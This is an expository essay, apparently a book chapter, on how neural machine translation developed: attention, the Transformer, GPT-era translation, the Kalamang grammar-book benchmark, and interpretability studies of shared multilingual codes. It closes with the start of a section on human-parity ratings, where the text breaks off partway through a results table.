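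The vector c has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They trained an encoder–decoder and found that its score fell steeply as sentences got longer. One test sentence describes a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The network translated the beginning well enough but rendered the quoted phrase as *en fonction de son état de santé*, "according to his state of health".

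Sutskever's group reported no such difficulty with long sentences. The group used networks with several layers and fed in each source sentence backwards. Reversing the words improved the scores markedly because it put the first source words close to the first words of the translation. So the bottleneck was a practical weakness, not a strict limit. But reversal only moves the problem, since it puts the last source words further from the end of the translation.

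### Attention

Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate vector for every source word and let the decoder combine them differently for each word of the translation. For the i-th word, the calculation is

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector for the j-th source word, which also carries information about the words around it, and sᵢ₋₁ is the state of the decoder just before it chooses its next word. A small network, a, scores each source word. The second line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the third line adds up the source vectors in those proportions to give cᵢ, which replaces the single fixed vector. Researchers call this mechanism attention.

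Suppose a system is translating "The box was in the pen" into French and has reached the last word, which could be *parc* (playpen) or *stylo* (writing pen). These scores are invented.

| Source word | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen | 3 | 20.1 | 0.64 |
| box | 2 | 7.4 | 0.23 |
| The, was, in, the | 0 each | 1 each | 0.03 each |

Suppose one number in each word's vector is −1 for "box", +1 for "ink" and 0 for the other words. In the combined vector, that number is 0.23 × (−1) = −0.23. If "ink" replaces "box" and gets the same score, the number becomes +0.23. A decoder that chooses *parc* when the number is negative and *stylo* when it is positive translates both sentences correctly, which a system that counts three-word sequences cannot do.

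A real network has hundreds of such numbers for each word and learns them from parallel text, so it may learn unhelpful ones. Attention lets "box" affect the choice but does not guarantee that it will. Google Translate and DeepL both used neural networks by the time of Davis's 2020 test, but they still chose the same pronoun in nearly every pair, regardless of the deciding word.

The gain in ordinary translation was large. These are BLEU scores from English into French. Moses was a standard statistical system.

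| System | All test sentences | Sentences with no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Encoder–decoder with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| The same, trained for longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The networks' vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words of each language, which explains much of Moses's lead in the first column. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, better than the plain encoder–decoder trained on sentences of up to 50. The network with attention also learned which words in the two languages correspond, though no one had marked them. When it translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, it gave most weight to "Area" for *zone* and then worked backwards through the other two words.

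### The Transformer

These networks still processed a sentence one word at a time, so engineers could not easily divide the work on a sentence among many processors. The Google team of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the word-by-word step and kept the attention. Their formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Each word has three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The program scores a pair of words by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, stops the scores from growing so large that nearly all the weight falls on one word. "Softmax", the same step as before, turns the scores into weights, and the program mixes the value vectors in those proportions.

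In the Transformer, each word in a sentence attends to the others, and the program can calculate this attention for all the source words at once. The formula ignores word order, so the program adds numbers to each word's vector to indicate the word's position.

The team presented the Transformer chiefly as a translation system. Their two main experiments were on translation, and a third was on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. The Transformer parsed better than all but one of the earlier systems they compared it with. These are the translation scores.

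| System | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system | 24.6 | 39.9 |
| Best earlier result, from several networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 |
| Transformer, smaller version | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, larger version | 28.4 | 41.8 |

Someone watching translation for signs of progress towards general ability would have learned little from these scores. Two points of BLEU is a good result, but translation into German had already improved by almost as much between Google's 2016 system and the best combination of networks, without leading to general ability. The reduction in computation was more important. The smaller Transformer beat every earlier system on German with about one twenty-third of the computation that went into the previous best. A design that needs so little computation and runs well on many processors can learn from far more text. Vaswani and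 colleagues planned to apply it to images, audio and video, but they made no forecast about general intelligence.

### Did it have to be translation?

Translation was a convenient problem for these researchers. In *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, Neubig (2017) used it to teach programs that turn one sequence into another, partly because translation is useful, widely known and a source of intuitive examples. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a set of standard tasks for comparing the speed of computer systems, included translation to represent recurrent networks, which process text word by word, because it had more data sets and publications than other uses of these networks. The English–German collection had about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the English–French one had about 36 million. Anyone could score a new system with BLEU in minutes.

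Translation also made it obvious that a network needs a way to find the right source word at each step, because word order differs between languages. Attention provides one. To this extent the causal claim is true. Translation led to this design, although other language tasks might have done so instead, since researchers were already using attention for reading comprehension and summarisation by 2017.

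Translating well does not make a system generally capable. A Transformer trained on 36 million sentence pairs can translate but do little else. OpenAI's researchers gave the same design broader abilities by training it to predict ordinary text.

### Translation as a by-product

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe training it on about eight million web pages, only to predict what comes next. They had deliberately removed non-English pages. To test translation, they gave the model pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign.

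GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several 2017 systems that had learned without parallel text but fell far below the 33.5 of the best such system in 2019. The researchers wrote that this surprised them, so they searched the training text for French. They found only 10 megabytes, about 500 times less than those other systems typically used.

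Ten megabytes of French is still about 1.7 million words at six bytes a word, or roughly twenty novels, and some of it came with translations. One page explained a French remark with the words "which translates as", and another quoted someone who disliked the word "perfume" but thought *parfum* somewhat better. Radford and colleagues had speculated that a model might learn to perform a task from demonstrations in its training text, since predicting the text requires continuing them.

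GPT-3, GPT-2's 2020 successor, was trained on text that was 93% English by word count. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports the BLEU scores below. The examples were sentence pairs in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and they did not change the model.

| | No examples | One example | 64 examples | Best system trained on parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
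| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

GPT-3 translated much better into English than out of it, as one would expect from a model trained mostly on English. From French and German into English, it beat the best systems trained specifically for translation that its developers could find, though they suspected that stronger ones existed.

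One example nearly doubled GPT-3's score for translation from Romanian. A single pair of sentences cannot teach Romanian, so the example must have helped mainly by showing the model what to do. The score without examples therefore depended on both the model's ability to translate and its ability to identify translation as the task.

*How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) found that a later OpenAI model outperformed both Microsoft's translation service and the best WMT systems when translating German, Japanese and Chinese into English. However, its scores were consistently weaker on metrics such as BLEU, which measure how much wording a translation shares with a reference translation.

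The same training improved many other abilities. Without any examples in its prompt, GPT-3 chose the right noun in 88.3% of the original Winograd schemas, compared with 70.7% for GPT-2, although some of the schemas were in GPT-3's training text. This fits the weaker form of the forecasting claim, that translation and other abilities improve together because they have a common cause.

But they improved unevenly. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers tried several phrasings of the task without success. Good translation requires distinguishing between the meanings of a word, so one would have expected a much higher score from the translation results.

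### Thirty million accidental translations

A language model's ability to translate without being explicitly trained to do so is easier to explain if its training text contains translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster looked for translations in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion adjustable values. They divided the text into documents or parts of documents.

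1. A program labelled the language of each word and picked out the pieces that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. These were 1.4% of the total.
2. The researchers read 100 of the English–French pieces. About 20% contained translations and another 20% contained related text, such as a summary in the other language. Most of the rest had foreign names and references, unrelated text from the same web page or people switching languages in conversation.
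3. A second program turned each sentence into a vector and matched sentences across the two languages whose vectors were close together. It found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of all the pieces.

This small share amounted to more than 30 million sentence pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only pairs that included English and could not detect translations shorter than a sentence. The pairs were also of good quality. An ordinary translation network trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard WMT collection.

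Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models on text in which they had replaced the translations with other text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

| Text removed | 1 billion values | 8 billion values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
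| All bilingual and other non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score without the translations, which were only 0.5% of its training examples. The larger model lost less than two points, or three when the prompt contained five examples. It seems to have learned to translate mostly from other text, as the unsupervised systems of 2017 did. The 17.3 in the last row is less remarkable than it looks, because the filters missed some foreign text and the ability to translate appeared only in languages that use the Latin alphabet.

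Nobody has shown that the pattern extends to the full PaLM. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one.

The search also found the labels that people write before translations. Researchers had usually prompted models with the English name of the target language, as in "French:". When Briakou and colleagues used the language's own name, as in "Français:", PaLM's average chrF score for translation out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0. chrF runs from 0 to 100 and works like BLEU, but compares short sequences of letters. Much of the gain came from PaLM answering in the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the label made no difference.

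By 2019, it should not have been very surprising that language models could translate. Unsupervised systems had already learned to translate French without a single sentence pair, reaching 28 BLEU, and the general models turned out to have had millions of pairs in their training data. It was harder to foresee that the same model, with no change to its training, would also summarise articles and answer questions. The evidence of generality is this range of tasks, of which translation is only one.

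### A language from one book

To test whether a model can learn to translate a new language, researchers need a language that is absent from the model's training text. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, for their 2023 benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book. The model receives a grammar of about 500 pages by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentence pairs. It then has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

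Translating from a grammar in the prompt is a stricter test than the earlier ones, because the model has to find almost everything it needs there. It also seems to test understanding more directly, since the grammar explains the language in ordinary English, and someone who understands the explanation can apply it to new sentences.

For the human comparison, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, with the sentence pairs and the internet for reference, according to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*. No language model matched him at first. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives chrF scores from English into Kalamang of 45.8 for the best original system and 57.0 for Tanzer. In early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the whole book in one prompt, scored 59.1.

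Google's Jeff Dean promoted the result as "In context language learning from a single grammar book!", according to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. Gemini was compared with a beginner who had never spoken Kalamang, so the result did not show that it translated as well as a Kalamang speaker. The test also had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy.

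It was also unclear which part of the book had helped, the explanations of grammar or the more than a thousand example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored the results with a variant of chrF that also accounts for word order.

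| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The book's explanations alone did worse than a plain word list a ninth as long. Adding them to the examples made no real difference to translation from Kalamang into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book did 3.6 points better than the examples, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the whole book containing more of the words in the test sentences. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when they tidied up the examples and added a word-by-word gloss to each. In the same direction, 800 words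 of well-chosen examples did better than the entire book.

They also trained a small, conventional translation network on the examples for about an hour. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but nearly six points lower than Gemini in the other direction. The network did not have the explanations and could not have followed them. A score of about 34 into Kalamang is therefore roughly as likely from a system that cannot use a grammar as from one that can, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

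Aycock and colleagues point out that this does not show that language models cannot understand a grammar book. Visser wrote for linguists, not learners. When the researchers replaced the explanations with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as rules of word order, Gemini got somewhat better at telling real sentences from scrambled ones. With 100 test sentences, the researchers could also have missed a small benefit to translation. It is also unclear whether people are different, because Tanzer had the examples too, and nobody knows how he would have done with the explanations alone.

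### Tests since 2024

Most later tests support the same conclusion. *Back to School* (2024), by Hus and Anastasopoulos, covered 16 languages. Shaw and colleagues report that in all but three cases, GPT-4 Turbo translated better with just a dictionary and example sentences than with the full grammar added. One exception was Chuvash, a language of Russia, for which adding the grammar raised the score from 22.9 to 26.6.

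Shaw and colleagues tested a large language model on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in central Africa but little text online. They expected the grammar to be most useful for sentences unlike its own examples, so half of their 2,000 test sentences were about health and humanitarian aid. Example sentences still worked best. The grammar was better than nothing but not enough by itself. Native speakers judged the model better at conveying meaning than at producing grammatical Kanuri.

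An example from *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, shows that a single correct translation can be misleading evidence that a model has applied a grammar rule. With a short grammar extract, the model translated a phrase as "go to the water". With a longer extract, which explained that the Manchu accusative can mark the means of travel, it correctly wrote "go by water". However, it had also written "by" when it had no grammar at all.

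The newest of these experiments trained models specifically to use such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on other languages, with rewards based on the chrF scores of their translations. Qwen3-4B improved from 25.6 to 34.6 on English into Kalamang, which was not one of the training languages. The researchers then trained it again with parts of the material missing.

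| Material in training and test | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, examples and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No examples | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Grammar again contributed least. But each prompt contained only two grammar passages, and the program selected them by matching strings of characters, so they may often have been irrelevant. Both models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and larger models may make better use of an explanation.

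One of the outputs shows that a fluent translation can be wrong. The Kalamang sentence meant "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". Without any materials, the model wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which is good English but shares only the name with the original.

Šnajdr and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 study by Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot that used invented languages and found that models have a measurable ability to learn from descriptions of grammar. Training on worked reasoning improved this ability greatly, but the models still had trouble with complex rules. Invented languages suit this question better than Kalamang does, because a researcher can change one rule, keep all the words the same and see whether the translation changes. The Kalamang finding therefore still holds for long reference grammars, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that models cannot learn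 from a rule stated in words.

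## Do translating machines find a common code beneath languages?

A language model learns to translate partly from text in one language at a time, so some of what it learns in one language must carry over to others. In 1949, Weaver hoped that languages shared a common basis. He imagined people in tall closed towers on a shared foundation, who can barely hear each other when they shout from tower to tower but talk easily when they go down to a great open basement. He suggested that the best way to translate from Chinese into Arabic might be to descend to "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language" and come up again in Arabic.

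Researchers have found that translation networks and language models use common internal codes for different languages, and that changing these codes changes the output. This is good evidence that the systems do more than match phrases, but it doesn't show that they understand meanings, because a machine can use a common code without understanding what the code expresses.

### Why engineers wanted an interlingua

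A direct translation system replaces source words with target words and then adjusts the result, as the 1954 program did. A transfer system analyses the grammar of the source sentence, converts that structure into one that suits the target language, and produces a sentence from it. Each set of conversion rules applies to one pair of languages. An interlingua system converts the source sentence into an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is independent of any one language, and produces the target sentence from that. Each language has one module that translates it into the interlingua and another that translates the interlingua into it, so no module is specific to a pair of languages.

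Translating directly between n languages takes n(n − 1) systems, because each language needs a separate system for each of the n − 1 others. An interlingua needs only 2n modules. Engineers can also translate everything through English, which takes 2(n − 1) systems.

| Languages | Separate systems | Modules with an interlingua | Systems through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
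| 10 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| 103 | 10,506 | 206 | 204 |

The last row uses the number of languages that Google Translate supported in 2016. Translating through English requires slightly fewer programs than translating through an interlingua, so the case for an interlingua depends on quality. French *Tu viens ?*, said to a friend, becomes "Are you coming?" in English, which doesn't show whether the German should be the familiar *Kommst du?* or the polite *Kommen Sie?*. A good interlingua would keep the distinction between familiar and polite forms.

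But an interlingua must then be able to record every distinction that any of its languages requires. For Jakobson's hired worker, that includes the worker's sex and whether the hiring was completed, and also the fact that an English text specifies neither. Adding a language with a new distinction may mean revising the modules for all the others.

R. H. Richens, a plant-breeding specialist, published *Interlingual Machine Translation* in 1958, but hand-built interlinguas had little practical success. Most working systems handled individual language pairs because a reliable system for several languages was too hard to build, according to *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016). The knowledge-based systems of the 1990s, which also translated through a representation of meaning, were mostly still toy systems.

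### Translating pairs a network had never seen

Johnson and colleagues used Google's existing encoder–decoder with attention and trained one network on several language pairs at once. They did not design an interlingua. Their only change was to put a marker at the start of each input naming the target language. To translate "Hello, how are you?" into Spanish, the program adds the marker for Spanish. Nothing marks the source language. All the languages share the network's adjustable values and a vocabulary of about 32,000 words and pieces of words.

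Using one network for several translation directions saved a great deal of computing. A network with 650 million values handled twelve directions, and its scores were on average only 2.5% below those of twelve separate networks with about 3 billion values in total.

The marker also let users request zero-shot translation, which is translation between two languages that were never paired in the network's training data. These are the BLEU scores from Portuguese into Spanish.

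| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| One network trained on those two directions and their reverses | 24.75 |
| Neural translation into English, then into Spanish | 30.91 |
| Network trained on Portuguese–Spanish sentence pairs | 31.50 |
| The network in the second row, after some training on such pairs | 31.77 |

A score above 20 for an untrained pair is impressive, but translating through English was clearly better. For Spanish and Japanese, which are much less alike, the zero-shot score was 9.14, about half the 18.00 achieved through English. If the network had acquired a complete interlingua, translating directly should have scored about as well as going through English. The last row suggests that the network was close to having one for Portuguese and Spanish, because it caught up with the specialised network after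 training on about a tenth as many Portuguese–Spanish pairs.

Google's announcement, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Schuster, Johnson and Thorat, 2016), featured a different language pair, Korean and Japanese. Google called these translations "reasonable", but neither the announcement nor the paper gives a score for them.

To look for a common code, Johnson and colleagues used 74 sentences, each available in English, Japanese and Korean. They had a network translate every version into the other two languages, for 444 translations in total. For each piece of output, they recorded the combined vector that attention had passed to the decoder. They then plotted all 9,978 vectors in three dimensions with a method that tries to keep close neighbours together.

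The vectors mostly grouped by meaning. One cluster, for example, contained the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, whichever language they came from. Schuster and colleagues concluded that the network must be encoding something about the meaning of a sentence and called this "a sign of existence of an interlingua".

The way the model is trained can explain part of the pattern. The decoder uses these vectors to choose English words, and it has to produce much the same words from the Japanese and Korean versions of a sentence, so training pushes their vectors together. This is still a kind of sharing, but it might be limited to what the decoder needs to produce the next word.

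The pattern was less clear in a second network, which was trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish. Many of its zero-shot translations into Spanish lay in a separate region from the translations it had been trained to make, and these tended to have lower scores. Across sentences, the correlation between this distance and BLEU was −0.42, so distance accounted for about 18% of the variation in the scores. This correlation cannot show that the separation caused the errors, because difficult sentences might produce both unusual vectors and poor translations.

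Another experiment by Johnson and colleagues gives causal evidence, but only about the choice of language. They fed a network a blend of two language markers while keeping the English sentence the same. Usually, the output switched from one language to the other when the mixture was about equal. But as they moved the marker for "I wonder what they'll do next!" from Russian towards Belarusian, the output passed through Ukrainian. The network could therefore keep roughly the same meaning while the marker changed the language, and it had placed related languages near each other.

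### "Secret language" and "thought vectors"

The day after Google's announcement, a Philippine news site published *Google's AI translation tool creates own secret language* (2016). In February 2017, the World Economic Forum ran Morris's *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language* (2017). MultiLingual's *Why zero-shot translation may be the most important MT development in localization* listed the invented language among the "hyperbolic claims" that made it easy to overlook the real advance.

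The headlines were wrong mainly in using the word "language". Engineers call any common representation an interlingua. Johnson and colleagues had found clusters of vectors, which had no sentences or grammar of their own and were not used for conversation. The vectors were not secret either, since the researchers could read every number in the network. However, the paper had encouraged the exaggeration a little. Its abstract mentions analyses that hint at a universal interlingua, but its conclusion states that the networks learn "a form of interlingua". One of its plots shows the untrained language pair partly separated, despite that conclusion.

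Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, had described a similar idea earlier. In May 2015, he told the Guardian that the company was trying to encode thoughts as lists of numbers, or "thought vectors". Android Authority (2015) reported his view that these could give machines a human-like common sense within a decade. In a talk at the Royal Society that year, quoted in BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019), Hinton described converting a sentence into a vector that "captures the meaning of the sentence".

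The encoder–decoder networks of 2014 turned a sentence into one vector that held enough information to produce a translation. But calling that vector a thought assumes that storing the information needed to translate a sentence is the same as understanding it.

### Do language models pass through English?

General language models learn mostly from English, so their common code might be English. A 2023 news report said that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes this claim as an example of a widespread assumption that nobody had tested.

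Wendler and colleagues tested it on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. Like other Transformers, Llama-2 has a stack of layers that each adjust the vector for every word. After the last layer, the program turns the resulting vector into probabilities for the next word. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies that last step to vectors from the middle of the stack to show roughly what the model would output if it stopped there.

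One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower"). The largest model has 80 layers, and its average results for translation into Chinese fell into three phases.

1. In layers 1 to 40, no word stood out.
2. In layers 41 to 70, the English word, such as "flower", was the most probable.
3. In layers 71 to 80, the correct Chinese word, such as 花, took over.

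The English word also appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. Wendler and colleagues found that most of each middle vector did not affect the choice of the next word. They concluded that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating everything into English first.

For example, suppose a vector has only two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for language, where negative means English and positive means Chinese. A word's score comes from multiplying each of its own two numbers by the matching number in the vector and adding the results.

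| | "flower" (0.9, −0.4) | 花 (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (10, 0) | 9 | 6 |
| Last layer: (10, 5) | 7 | 10 |

The middle vector contains no information about language, because its second number is 0. The English word is still favored, by odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, only because it is more closely tied to the concept. Adding 5 to the language number reverses the odds. The logit lens would therefore show "flower" whether the model had translated *fleur* into English or had represented the concept without a language.

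Wendler and colleagues read the vectors without changing any of them, so their evidence is correlational and cannot show that Llama-2 uses the English-like stage to reach the Chinese word. The same applies to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), which found that when models solved mathematics problems, their internal predictions developed in much the same way across the 11 languages studied, broadly in line with English.

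### Replacing one concept with another

To find out whether a model uses a shared code to produce its output, researchers have to change the code and see whether the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", each active in only a few texts and often matching a recognisable concept. They then gave the model the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small".

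Researchers identified 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active in all three languages. They also measured the overlap between paragraphs and their translations by dividing the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. These results are correlations, and two models are too few to show that sharing increases with size.

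The causal evidence comes from three replacements.

- When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- When they replaced the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- When they replaced the features that identify the language, the answer came out in the new language.

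The model therefore uses separate parts for the relation, the word and the language, and at least the first two work across languages. But the synonym features changed the answer only at about four times their normal strength, so the experiment may exaggerate how much they matter in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes.

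They also found a bias towards English in the model. Its features for "large" affected English words more directly than French or Chinese ones, and the researchers described English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) introduced concept patching, a method that works on translation itself. It copied vectors from a German–Italian translation into a French–Chinese translation of a different word. In *When Meanings Meet* (2026), Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied the method to 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a small model for European languages.

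1. The model translates "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. The researchers record its vectors for the source word and average them.
2. The model starts to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French.
3. The researchers overwrite its vectors for "skirt" with the average for "mill".
4. The model outputs *moulin*, the French for "mill".

For most language pairs, the patched model produced the intended word at least as often as when it translated that word normally. This was already true early in training. If the model had separate Spanish and Polish codes for "mill", it probably could not have used their average to produce the French word. The results depended more on the output language than on the input language, and English gained more than Chinese or Russian.

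Körner and colleagues then read the outputs and found that some of the apparent improvement did not come from better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model sometimes chose "avocado", while the patched one chose "attorney", because the other languages in the average do not use one word for both. Patching raised the score because the test expected "attorney", but it would have caused an error in a text about salad. The experiment also covered only single nouns.

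### English comes before the content

Qian and Scherrer (*Language Defaults Before Content*, 2026) used whole sentences and separated the choice of language from the content more carefully. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a vector from the good translation of an unrelated sentence. If the unrelated sentence's vector works as well as the original sentence's, the vector does not supply the content at that layer.

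They found the same order in three models, and the table gives the layer at which each effect began.

| Model | Layers in the model | Switch to English | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Gemma, a vector from a good translation into English switched most outputs to English at layer 16, but a vector from an unrelated sentence did so equally well. At layer 17, the vector from the good translation began to improve the output, raising its score on a variant of chrF by 1.8 points, while the vector from the unrelated sentence lowered it by 2.4. The result was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test. When the vector came from the same question in a language in which Gemma had answered correctly, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. When it came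 from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

This is evidence against the simple account that a model first writes an English translation internally and then translates that. The signal for English at layer 16 is the same whatever the sentence is about, so it works more like a default setting. But Qian and Scherrer changed only the vector at the last position of the prompt, so they may have missed content that reached other positions earlier. The evidence for the final stage is weaker, because copying a vector hardly ever switched the output between closely related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian.

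English is probably the default because of the training text. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that point to this explanation and reports that, similarly, models that write code in the wrong programming language tend to use Python, which is overrepresented in their training data. Training can also change how much the languages share. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), concept patching from Japanese into English succeeded 58.8% of the time after training based on translated summaries, compared with 39.8% after ordinary training. Training therefore builds the common basement, and builds it better for some languages than for others. This basement can exist without the universal language that Weaver hoped people would discover.

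### Is a common code a grasp of meaning?

A shared code explains how a model can use in Estonian what it learned in English, but it cannot by itself show understanding. Suppose phrasebooks in fifty languages all number their phrases the same way, so that 47 is always "Where is the station?". The numbers are a perfect interlingua for those phrases, because they favour no language and each language needs only one list, yet nobody would say that the books understand the question.

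But the phrasebook has no parts that can be recombined. Changing the number 47 cannot turn a question about a station into one about a hospital unless the hospital question is also listed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers could replace "small" with "hot" without changing the relation or the language, and the model still gave the right answer for "hot". This is better evidence for an internal model than the sharing between languages is.

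Suppose, for illustration, that a system with an internal model of what texts describe would share features across languages with probability 0.95, and that a system that had learned only patterns of word use would do so with probability 0.8. The second figure is high because the unsupervised systems of 2017 had already matched French and English words from such patterns. The likelihood ratio for shared features is then 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2. If the probabilities of passing the replacement tests are 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio for passing them is 3.

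Neither result shows a connection between the code and the world. Text about tickling in fifty languages gives a model more evidence about how people use the word "tickle", but it adds no sensation. Anyone who thinks understanding requires such a connection therefore has little reason to be persuaded by the discovery of shared features.

If understanding requires only a model of the situation, the experiments so far are encouraging but too simple. Most concern single words, and a shared code for "playpen" helps only if the model can use the rest of the sentence to select that meaning of "pen". A more demanding experiment would take "The box was in the pen", replace the features for "box" with those for "ink" taken from a Chinese text, and check whether the French translation of "pen" changes from *parc* to *stylo*. If this worked on many new sentences with different objects and containers,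 the shared code would have to include usable information about what fits inside what.

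## What "as good as a human translator" has measured

Most claims about the quality of machine translation rest on ratings of its output. The boldest is human parity, which means that raters find no reliable difference in quality between machine and human translations on a given test. Google came close to claiming parity in 2016, and Microsoft claimed it in 2018. By 2025, human translations ranked below the top group for most of the language pairs that raters judged in WMT, the field's annual comparison.

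Whoever runs such a test has to make five choices, and each can change the result.

- The human translations may come from an experienced professional, a hurried agency or someone correcting a machine's draft.
- The texts may be short news sentences or long conversations full of slang.
- Raters may see one sentence at a time or a whole article.
- The raters themselves may be professional translators or bilingual people working online.
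- A statistical test then has to separate real differences from chance, and some tests are much more sensitive than others.

### Google's side-by-side ratings

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), a Google team led by Yonghui Wu described the company's first neural translation service. For each of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, raters fluent in both languages saw three translations side by side: the old statistical system's, the neural system's and a human's. They scored each translation from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

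| | Statistical | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
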